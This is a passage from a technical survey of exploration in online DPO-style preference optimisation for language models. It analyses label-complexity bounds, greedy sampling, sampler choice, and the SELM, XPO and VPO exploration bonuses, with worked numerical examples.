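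where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features of a response and $\theta$ holds one trainable weight per feature. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary in the responses of two policies. Suppose the best policy's responses to a prompt vary widely in length, while those of the sampling policy are all about equally long. Comparisons between the latter then say little about the value of length, and coverage is poor. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio of the best policy's variance to the sampling policy's, over all combinations of features, so a high $C$ means poor coverage.

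If $r_k$ is a bound on the distance between the current weights and the best ones after round $k$, and each round collects $n$ pairs, the bound for the next round satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $C(r)$ is the worst coverage number of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. When $n$ is large enough for the first update to reduce the distance, $C$ falls as well, so the same number of labels achieves more in the next round. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

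Offline data lack this advantage because every pair comes from the starting model. To get within distance $\varepsilon$ of the best weights, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ is the starting value. Online DPO needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger, where $R$ is the greatest distance the analysis allows. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 100,000 labels offline and 10,000 online, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

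The analysis assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy has the form above, and that its responses vary in every combination of features. It also assumes that coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the best policy. The label counts require beta to be roughly $1/R$, which amounts to assuming that rewards are bounded. A real network's features change as it trains, so the theorem describes a simplified version of DPO. Its constants are also large. The required batch size includes a factor of about 2,800 before multiplication by $C$, so the result shows how the number of labels scales but can't be used to estimate how many a developer should buy.

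Kim, Yun and colleagues accept that the first batch must contain at least about $C$ pairs, citing Xie and colleagues' result as the reason. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$, and so with $1/\beta$. Their theorem therefore shows that each further gain in accuracy can require few additional pairs, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to find the first good responses.

The theorem also implies that if coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches its target, the most efficient plan is a large first batch, then progressively smaller ones, and a large final batch. The first batch has to be large to overcome poor coverage, and the last to provide precision. Equal batches, which are common in practice, would then waste labels in the middle of training.

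### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Another group of results shows that a learner can do well by using its current reward estimates as they are. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a loop that fits a reward model to all labels collected so far, then uses the exact best policy for that model in the next round. They call this greedy sampling because it adds nothing to the estimates to encourage exploration. The policy is still random because the KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model can give.

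They prove that regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Under earlier guarantees for preferences that need not follow Bradley–Terry, it could grow with the square root. From round 100 to round 10,000, the logarithm doubles, while the square root grows tenfold.

The proof depends on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the best policy gives any response is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's. Data from one policy are therefore informative about any other policy that could be the best. Without the penalty, the best policy could always give a response that the sampling policy almost never gives.

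The same limit appears in the regret bound as a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the result does not contradict Proposition 2.1. The table lists this factor beside the number of rounds in Xie and colleagues' construction.

| Beta | Rounds without progress in Proposition 2.1 | Factor in Wu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside its range | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | Outside its range | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10⁸ |
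| 0.03 | 32 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A logarithmic bound multiplied by $3 \times 10^{14}$ is too large to be informative for a run of a few thousand rounds. The guarantee for greedy sampling is informative when beta is large relative to the differences in reward, so that the best policy stays close to the reference model. Wu and colleagues' simulation was in this range, with six possible responses and a beta of 1. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus. But no response could be more than 2.7 times as likely under the best policy as under the reference model, so the simulation didn't test how well greedy sampling finds rare responses.

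*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee using a less demanding measure, which judges only the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest and ignores how the policy spreads its probability over the rest. On this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs, and the result extends to online DPO when each round minimises the loss exactly. The reference model must stay fixed, and the set of candidate reward models must include the true one. Under every candidate, the best response must also score higher than all others by at least some minimum margin. Because of this margin, a reward model that is only roughly right can still identify the best response.

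Kang's conditions exclude Xie and colleagues' construction because one of its two candidate policies is the reference model, whose implicit rewards are all equal. The construction meets the conditions if the wrong candidate instead gives the ordinary response a higher implicit reward by some margin. The loop can still follow that candidate until it samples the good response. Regret then has a limit, but it can be enormous. Kang's measure also assumes that someone can find the highest-scoring response among all those the model might write, whereas a deployed language model usually samples a response, or at best picks the top one from a few samples.

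Whether passive exploration is enough therefore depends mainly on how often the starting model writes good responses. A developer can estimate this before training by sampling responses to a few prompts and judging them. If none of 1,000 samples for a prompt is good, the probability of a good one is very likely below 0.3%. The case for passive exploration is strong if good responses appear regularly in these samples, and weak if they don't and beta is small.

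### Which policies supply the two responses

The two responses in a pair can come from different policies. Xie and colleagues' method and Wu and colleagues' greedy loop both draw one from the current policy and the other from the reference model. This can produce more useful comparisons, as policy Q shows. When both responses come from Q, 81% of the pairs compare D with itself, and only 18% compare it with something else. When one comes from the reference model, which gives D a probability of 0.1, the share that compare D with something else rises to 82%. Real responses are rarely identical, but a policy that has settled on one kind of answer will produce many near-duplicates.

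Xie and colleagues state that, at a small beta, drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent their method from exploring properly, even when the reference model has good coverage. Their theory also allows other fixed sources for the second response, and some changing ones, such as a random choice among all earlier policies. But in their experiments they drew both responses from the current policy, so they didn't test the sampler in their main algorithm.

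Kim, Yun and colleagues propose drawing half of the data from the current policy and half from a distribution designed before training to vary the features as much as possible. In their linear setting, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. The designed half goes beyond passive exploration by deliberately including responses that the model would rarely write. Computing the design requires known features and a separate calculation over the possible responses to each prompt, so the method can't be used directly with a language model.

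The sampler can also affect which policy the loop converges to. If Bradley–Terry holds and every response has some chance of being drawn, DPO with unlimited labels has the same best policy whatever the sampler. Chen and colleagues show that when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, the best policy for IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, can depend on the sampler. IPO in effect scores each response by its average win rate against the responses the sampler supplies.

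Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of comparisons, while B beats C in 99%. If the sampler draws all three equally often, A's average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, because B beats C so often. IPO therefore favours B, even though A beats both B and C more often than it loses to them. If the sampler draws A 98% of the time and the others 1% each, the averages are 0.500 for A and 0.495 for B, so IPO favours A.

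Even when the ranking is stable, the sampler can change how strongly IPO favours the best response. Suppose preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 4 higher than C's. A and B both beat C nearly always, so comparisons with C hardly distinguish A from B. With equal sampling, a uniform reference model and beta at 0.1, IPO makes A 4.8 times as likely as B. If the sampler instead draws A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, the ratio rises to 8.1. Sampling the better responses more often separates them more clearly but also reduces variety.

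This effect can reinforce itself over many rounds, because a more concentrated policy produces more concentrated samples. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences have a consistent order, large updates combined with sampling mostly from the current policy can make the policy collapse onto very few responses. When preferences are circular, the policy can keep oscillating. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that mostly gives A produces data in which C wins. Once the policy mostly gives C, B wins, and then A again.

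Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee a stable outcome, and a parallel analysis of DPO shows similar dynamics. The proofs assume the learner knows the true win rates, so noisy labels cannot explain the instability. The two controls in their model are the share of samples from the current policy and how far each round moves the reference model towards that policy. A developer who sees variety fall from round to round can therefore include more responses from an earlier model or keep the reference model fixed.

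### The cost of generating pairs

Online DPO requires generating and judging responses as well as training on them. Selecting only the most useful pairs afterwards saves training time, but all the responses still have to be generated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore select prompts before generating most of the responses.

Their method, DOTA, groups similar prompts into clusters and generates pairs for a small sample from each. It scores every pair by the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. A high score means the policy strongly favours the response the judge rejected. DOTA then generates more pairs from the clusters with high average scores, and adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled so it doesn't keep returning to the same few.

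With three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA used about a third of the total computation required when using every prompt, with comparable accuracy on 13 downstream tasks. It also needed about half the computation of the best competing selection methods. The theoretical support for the score is weaker than this experimental evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that all pairs have nearly the same gradient weight while the policy stays close to its reference model, but this alone doesn't imply that pairs with higher scores produce larger gradients.

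DOTA's bonus directs the search towards neglected prompts, but the responses to each prompt still come from the current policy, so a rare good response to a given prompt is no easier to find. In Xie and colleagues' construction at beta 0.01, the policy writes such a response once in 268,000 attempts, so finding it would take an average of 268,000 responses to that one prompt.

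## Adding an exploration bonus to DPO

Sampling alone may take a very long time to produce a rare response. An exploration bonus is meant to shorten this time by changing the training objective so that the next policy gives more probability to responses of uncertain quality. In May 2024, three research groups independently published almost the same bonus for DPO. Zhang and colleagues proposed SELM, Xie and colleagues proposed Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), and Cen, Mei and colleagues proposed a more general method, VPO, in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. All three methods add one term to the DPO loss to lower the log-probability of familiar responses.

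### Two reward models that fit the same label

The argument for the bonus starts from the ambiguity that policies P and Q illustrate. Each is the best policy for a different reward model, and both reward models fit the label "A is better than B" equally well. P's reward model scores C and D 0.04 below A, while Q's scores D 0.41 above A.

Under the principle of optimism, the developer should act on Q's reward model because it predicts a higher reward. Q gives D 90% of the time, so the developer gets labels for D immediately. If D is better than A, the developer has found a better response. If it isn't, the new labels are evidence against the reward model that overrated D. Xie and colleagues justify the principle in the same way, arguing that an optimistic choice brings either a high reward or useful information.

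In its simplest form, Zhang and colleagues' objective selects a reward model by solving

$$\max_{r}\; \Big\{ -\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha \max_{y} r(x,y) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. With a larger $\alpha$, the solution can fit the labels less well if that gives a higher top score.

This formula has a loophole because adding 10 to every reward raises the top score by 10 and leaves the loss unchanged. The top score therefore needs a baseline, and SELM uses the average reward of the reference model's responses.

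### From optimism to a term in the DPO loss

Zhang and colleagues also replace the single best response with a policy and add the usual KL penalty. The result is a two-level problem, with a search for a policy inside a search for a reward model:

$$\max_{r}\; \Big\{ -\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha \max_{\pi} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y')] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big) \Big\}$$

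The baseline doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the inner problem is the RLHF problem, and its solution is again the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting that solution turns the large bracket into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y')]$$

The next step writes the reward as the implicit reward of a policy, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ then becomes the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over all responses. This sum is 1, so its logarithm is zero and only the baseline remains. Changing the sign and dropping a constant gives SELM's objective:

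$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The derivation began with a term for high-scoring responses, but the final formula contains only the responses of the reference model. Because probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the probability of these responses raises the probability of others. Up to a constant, the added term equals $-\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. SELM therefore encourages distance from the reference model as measured by this KL divergence, while the RLHF objective penalises distance measured with the two arguments swapped.

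The next table gives the value of the full objective for three policies, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The objective includes the constant $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ so that the added term is zero for the reference model.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average log-ratio on reference samples | DPO loss | DPO loss plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.17 | 0.621 | 0.604 |
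| Q | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −1.94 | 0.621 | 0.427 |
| Q with C and D exchanged | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | −1.60 | 0.621 | 0.461 |

The bonus breaks the tie between P and Q in favour of Q, as optimism requires. Q also scores better than the policy that concentrates on C, but only because the reference model generates D half as often as C. The calculation doesn't depend on how good C and D are.

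### SELM's training loop

Zhang and colleagues start from an existing set of preference pairs and divide it into three equal portions. Each round uses one portion:

1. For each prompt, generate one new response from the current reference model.
2. Have a ranking model order three responses: the new one and the two in the data set's pair. Keep the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss plus the bonus, and compute the bonus on the new responses.
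4. Use the trained policy as the reference model for the next round.

At most one response in each pair is new, so the loop never compares two of the model's own responses. If the new response ranks in the middle, it drops out of the pair and does not contribute to the DPO loss, but the bonus still lowers its probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing the new response only with the chosen one and replacing one member of the pair according to the result, but this worked less well.

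When the new response ranks first, the two terms push its log-probability in opposite directions. The DPO term raises it with strength $\beta w$, where $w$ is the gradient weight of the pair, and the bonus lowers it with strength $\alpha\beta$. The DPO term is stronger as long as $w$ exceeds $\alpha$. Since $w$ starts at 0.5, a small $\alpha$ keeps the bonus weaker until the margin is large. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the two terms balance at a margin of about 4.6.

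Developers who copy settings from these papers need to check what $\alpha$ multiplies. The bonus coefficient is $\alpha\beta$ in SELM's derivation but $\alpha$ in its pseudocode. XPO uses $\alpha$, and VPO uses $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same $\alpha$ can therefore make the bonus ten times stronger or weaker.

### What the bonus does with separate logits

If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the bonus is simple. A training step changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to

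$$\alpha\beta\,\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The bonus pushes up the probability of responses that have become more likely than under the reference model and pushes down the probability of those that have become less likely. It has no effect at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical. After that, it amplifies the changes that the DPO loss has started.

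The next table shows these pushes, in units of $\alpha\beta$, for policies that ordinary DPO reaches after training on the one pair. The two reference models are the ones from the earlier examples. One already ranks A above B, and the other ranks B far above A.

| Reference model | Policy after some DPO | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.11, 0.16, 0.08 | +0.258 | −0.190 | −0.045 | −0.022 |
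| 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.24, 0.12 | +0.099 | −0.161 | +0.041 | +0.021 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.07, 0.18, 0.09 | +0.560 | −0.528 | −0.021 | −0.011 |

In the first and last rows, the bonus pushes both unseen responses down and pushes up A, the response that has already won its comparison. It raises C and D only in the middle row, where DPO is temporarily raising them too. Even there, the push on C is twice the push on D because C is twice as common under the reference model. A response that the reference model writes once in a billion times would get a push 200 million times weaker than C's.

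These results are consistent with the comparison of P and Q, which looked at the value of the objective and not at the path that training takes. With the bonus, Q, the policy that concentrates on D, has a lower objective than P, but gradient descent from the reference model doesn't move towards Q when each response has its own logit.

Part of this analysis also holds for real networks. The gradient of a policy's log-probability, averaged over the policy's own responses, is always zero, so the expected gradient of the bonus is zero at the start of each round. But SELM estimates this average from a single response per prompt. For that prompt, the bonus lowers the probability of the sampled response from the first step and raises the combined probability of all the others. With long responses, one sample represents very little of the distribution, so this effect may matter more than the average.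 The network's shared weights determine which responses gain probability, and these could be different answers, unusual wordings of the same answer or faulty text.

### Theorem 5.1 and the selection of good responses

Zhang and colleagues claim more for the bonus than novelty. They say that it favours unseen responses with high potential and so corrects what they regard as DPO's indiscriminate preference for anything unseen. Their Theorem 5.1 supports this claim by defining a policy that is supposed to produce low-reward responses. For any policy $\pi_\rho$ with implicit reward $\hat r_\rho$, it is

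$$\pi_\rho^{\min} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r_\rho(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\rho)$$

The theorem states that minimising the bonus term lowers the likelihood of responses from $\pi_\rho^{\min}$. The RLHF solution, with the sign of the reward reversed, shows what this policy is:

$$\pi_\rho^{\min} \;\propto\; \pi_\rho\, e^{-\hat r_\rho/\beta} \;=\; \pi_\rho \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\rho} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

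For any starting $\pi_\rho$, the "lowest-reward" policy is the reference model. The theorem therefore reduces to the tautology that lowering the log-probability of the reference model's responses lowers that log-probability. The proof in the paper's appendix derives the same identity and concludes from it that the reference model has the lowest implicit reward.

That interpretation leaves out the KL term. At beta 0.1, the implicit rewards of policy Q are −0.19 for A, −0.34 for B, −0.19 for C and +0.22 for D. Always answering with B would give the lowest average, −0.34. The reference model averages −0.19, and one in ten of its responses is D, which has the highest implicit reward. The reference model minimises the combined expression only because the KL penalty for always answering with B outweighs B's lower implicit reward.

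Zhang and colleagues also interpret the gradient of the bonus as steering the policy away from low rewards. They rewrite the gradient as an average over the policy's own responses, each weighted by $e^{-\hat r_\theta/\beta}$, so responses with a low implicit reward get the largest weights. But this weight equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so a low implicit reward means only that a response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, which isn't evidence of poor quality when nobody has labelled the response.

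The same problem affects two of the paper's measurements. On held-out pairs, SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses, which doesn't show that it distinguishes good responses from bad ones any better. SELM's own responses also had higher average implicit rewards than DPO's on most prompts. If each model scored its own responses, this average estimates beta times the policy's KL divergence from its reference model, so the result would show that SELM had moved further from its reference model than DPO had, whether towards better or worse responses.

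The bonus therefore doesn't identify which unseen responses are good. Under the principle of optimism, it only needs to direct the search towards responses whose quality is uncertain, since labelling them afterwards shows which are good. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing bonuses can fail to direct the search this way.

### An objective without a minimum

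The DPO loss is never negative, but the bonus can fall without limit. If a response has a positive probability under the reference model, driving its probability under the policy towards zero drives the logarithm of that probability towards minus infinity. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this if no pair contains the response.

Suppose we change policy P by reducing the probability of C from 0.2 to $2 \times 10^{-11}$ and giving the difference to D, whose probability rises to 0.3. The DPO loss is still 0.621, but the average log-ratio on reference samples falls to −4.66, and the full objective falls to 0.154, well below Q's 0.427. If we reduce C's probability to $2 \times 10^{-101}$, the objective is about −3.99. The corresponding reward model gives the untried response C an extremely low score. This change is pessimistic about C, yet it improves the objective because it lowers the baseline.

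As the log-probability of a response falls, the DPO loss eventually rises at a rate of $\beta$ times the share of all pairs that the response has won, while the bonus falls at a rate of $\alpha\beta$ times the response's reference probability. The labels therefore prevent this kind of collapse if the share of all pairs that the response has won is greater than $\alpha$ times its reference probability. But they don't stop A and B from falling together, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

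The theoretical results rule out the problem by assumption. Zhang and colleagues assume that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|$ never exceeds a constant for any policy the model can represent, and Xie and colleagues assume that it never exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$. With such a limit, the bonus can lower the loss by at most a fixed amount. A neural network has no built-in limit, so in practice a small $\alpha$ and a short training run have to limit the bonus's effect.

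### XPO compares new responses with the reference model

XPO follows the online DPO loop, except that the second response in each pair comes from the original reference model. After $t$ rounds, it chooses the next policy by minimising

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{c,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{r,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,i} \mid x_i)} \right)$$

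where $\tilde y_i$ is the response from the reference model in round $i$, whether the judge chose it or rejected it. The bonus needs no extra text, because the pairs already contain these responses. At the end, the developer picks the best of all the policies on validation data. Unlike SELM, XPO never replaces the reference model, so the bonus always measures distance from the original model. In SELM, each reset moves the starting point to the latest policy.

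Xie and colleagues derive the bonus from the value of a prompt, which is the highest score that any policy can reach on the RLHF objective for that prompt. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, this value satisfies

$$V^*(x) = r(x,y) + \beta \Big( \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi^*(y \mid x) \Big)$$

for every response $y$. The same expression, with another policy in place of $\pi^*$, gives an estimate of the value that this policy implies. The reward $r(x,y)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so lowering the log-probability of a reference response raises the implied value. The bonus thus selects policies that imply a high value, and the labels eliminate those whose implied rewards are wrong.

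Because of this identity, the shortfall of any policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi^*\big]}_{\text{implied value too low}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r_\pi - r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\pi - r\big]}_{\text{own responses overrated}}$$

P and Q can fall short for different reasons. The next table uses the two sets of true rewards from the earlier examples, again with beta at 0.1.

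| True rewards | Policy | Shortfall | Implied value too low | Own responses overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C equal to A, D better than A by 0.41 | P | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0 |
| C and D each worse than A by 1 | Q | 1.033 | 0.075 | 0.958 |

When D is excellent, P falls short only because its implied value is too low, which is the part of the shortfall that the bonus acts on. Q's shortfall when D is bad comes almost entirely from overrating its own responses. Labels reduce this part, especially when each pair contains one response from the policy and one from the reference model, because the formula compares the errors on those two kinds of response. This is why XPO uses this unusual sampler.

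The split requires that the prompt and the tokens chosen so far fully determine the model's next input, as they do in text generation. Xie and colleagues note that the identity for single responses fails when the environment responds randomly, and they believe the DPO objective itself would then need changes. One such case would be a conversation in which a user replies between the model's turns.

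### The guarantee for XPO

The main theorem about XPO depends on a measure called coverability. For a set of policies $\Pi$, it is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{y,\; \pi \in \Pi}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

The minimum runs over all sampling distributions $\mu$, so coverability describes how well the best sampler could cover every policy in the set, and nobody needs to know what that sampler is. For a single prompt, coverability is the highest probability that any policy in the set gives each response, summed over all responses. For the set that contains only P and Q, this is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. Coverability is small when the policies overlap or when there are few responses to choose from.

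Xie and colleagues assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that $\Pi$ contains the best policy, and that log-ratios stay within $V_{\max}/\beta$. If the total reward of a response lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\alpha$ has the right value, then after $T$ labelled pairs the best policy found falls short by at most about

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

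with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. Up to logarithms, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels.

Unlike the worst case for passive exploration, this bound doesn't grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. In the two-response construction behind Proposition 2.1, coverability is at most 2, however rare the good response is. The first pair usually consists of two ordinary responses, after which the DPO loss is the same for both candidate policies but the bonus differs. At $\beta = 0.01$, the log-probability of the ordinary response is −37.5 under the best policy and nearly zero under the reference model. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore makes XPO switch to the best policy, which gives the good response almost every time. The judge then prefers that response in 62% of comparisons with the ordinary one. About a hundred labels are enough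 to distinguish this rate from chance with reasonable confidence.

However, the bound depends exponentially on the range of the rewards. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 7.4 for a range of 1 and 403 for a range of 3, and the number of labels grows with the square of this factor. Xie and colleagues consider this intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response wins nearly every comparison, it takes many labels to measure how much better it is.

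Coverability can also be enormous. If the model could represent every possible policy, coverability would equal the number of possible responses. The theorem is useful for language models only if the policies a network can represent are similar enough to keep coverability small. The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on coverability, so a developer can't calculate it and has to find it by trial and error.

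The most important condition is that each round minimises the objective exactly. Xie and colleagues note that the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for simple policies whose logits are linear in known features. A non-convex objective can have local minima where gradient descent stops before reaching the lowest value. They expect minimisation to become harder as beta approaches zero, which is also where XPO's advantage over passive exploration is largest.

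In the two-response construction, gradient descent can be far slower than exact minimisation. Suppose the two responses have separate logits and all reference samples so far are ordinary. The bonus then raises the good response's logit in proportion to that response's current probability, which starts at 1 in 268,000. With $\alpha$ and the learning rate both at 1, plain gradient descent needs about 134,000 steps to make the good response likely. XPO would still save labels, because these steps use only computing time, but a training run of ordinary length would end long before the good response became likely.

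### The guarantee for SELM

Xie and colleagues noted in May 2024 that SELM had no guarantee on the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues added one in a later version and say plainly that the proof technique comes from Xie and colleagues and isn't their own contribution. Their Theorem 5.3 bounds the regret after $T$ rounds by a constant times

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{PGEC}}\; e^{2R}\; T \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$$

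where $R$ is the limit on $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|$. The coefficient $d_{\mathrm{PGEC}}$ measures how well errors on past comparisons predict errors on new ones. For policies whose logits are linear in $d$ features, it is roughly $d$. Since regret grows with the square root of $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

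SELM's bound has a much worse constant than XPO's. XPO's bound is proportional to $V_{\max}$, which is $\beta$ times the limit on log-ratios, but SELM's is exponential in that limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the log-ratios of the best policy can be as large as $1/\beta$. The factor outside the square root is then $e^{1/\beta}$, the same as in Wu and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling, which uses no bonus. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SELM needs fewer labels than passive exploration when $\beta$ is small.

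The exponent also appears to be too small. The proof balances two terms by choosing a parameter $\eta$, and substituting that choice into either term gives $e^{4R}$ under the square root instead of $e^{2R}$. This doesn't change the growth with $T$, but the factor outside the root becomes $e^{2R}$, which is about 490 million for $R = 10$.

The theorem covers a different algorithm from the one in the experiments, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the experimental version. The theoretical version starts without preference data, draws one response from the latest policy and one from the reference model, and keeps every pair, much as XPO does. As written, it also resets the reference model after each round, which would make both responses come from the same policy, but the proof measures regret with a single fixed reference model. The experimental version ranks one new response against an existing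 pair and trains on one portion of the data at a time.

### VPO and the choice of baseline

Cen and colleagues close the loophole in the simple optimistic objective more generally. Their method, VPO, allows only reward models whose average reward is zero over a fixed distribution of responses, the calibration distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

The bonus then follows in a few steps. The value of the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward model $r$ equals $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for every response, so it also equals the average of this expression over $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The reward part of the average is zero by construction, which leaves

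$$J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

VPO therefore trains the policy with

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + s\,\alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where the sign $s$ is +1 when the model can collect new comparisons and −1 when the data are fixed. If the calibration distribution is the reference model and $s$ is +1, this is SELM's objective. Cen and colleagues accordingly describe SELM and XPO as versions of VPO with particular calibration distributions. The online term pushes the policy away from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, and the offline term pulls it towards $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

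**Online VPO.** The loop draws both responses from the current policy and keeps all earlier pairs. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ known features and that the list of weights has a length of at most $C$. Apart from logarithms, regret after $T$ rounds is then at most proportional to

$$e^{2C + C/\beta} \sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to the reference model. With $C = 1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at beta 0.1 and $2 \times 10^{15}$ at beta 0.03.

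The part of this factor that depends on beta comes from the sampler. The proof has to control errors on pairs of one response from the policy and one from the calibration distribution, but the labels compare two responses from the policy. The proof therefore allows for the policy making calibration responses up to $e^{2C/\beta}$ times less likely than the reference model does. This step would be unnecessary if one of the two labelled responses came from the calibration distribution, as in XPO, where that distribution is the reference model.

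In one of their online experiments, Cen and colleagues use the rejected responses collected so far as the calibration distribution. With a separate logit for each response, the bonus changes each logit in proportion to $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, so it now has an effect from the first step. Suppose the reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and B is the only rejected response. In units of $\alpha\beta$, the initial pushes on the logits are +0.4 for A, −0.7 for B, +0.2 for C and +0.1 for D. The bonus raises the logits of unseen responses immediately, but again in proportion to how probable those responses already are.

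In this form, the bonus mostly further lowers the likelihood of rejected responses, which DPO already does. It doesn't fade as the margin grows, so it could worsen likelihood displacement when chosen and rejected responses are similar. Cen and colleagues weaken it during training by dividing $\alpha$ by the square root of the number of steps plus one. Their theorem doesn't cover using rejected responses for calibration, because the policy generates them and the theorem requires a calibration distribution that is fixed and independent of the algorithm.

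**Offline VPO.** Reversing the bonus's sign turns it into a penalty on reward models that imply a high value. Because the data are fixed, no new label can correct an overrated response, so optimism has no benefit and pessimism is safer. With the reference model as calibration distribution, beta at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the objective is 0.638 for P and 0.815 for Q, so the penalty makes P the better policy, although Q was better online.

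Cen and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a familiar form of pessimism. For each policy, consider the reward model that makes it look worst, with a penalty for fitting the labels badly, and then choose the policy that does best under this treatment:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{r}\; \Big\{ J(r,\pi) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

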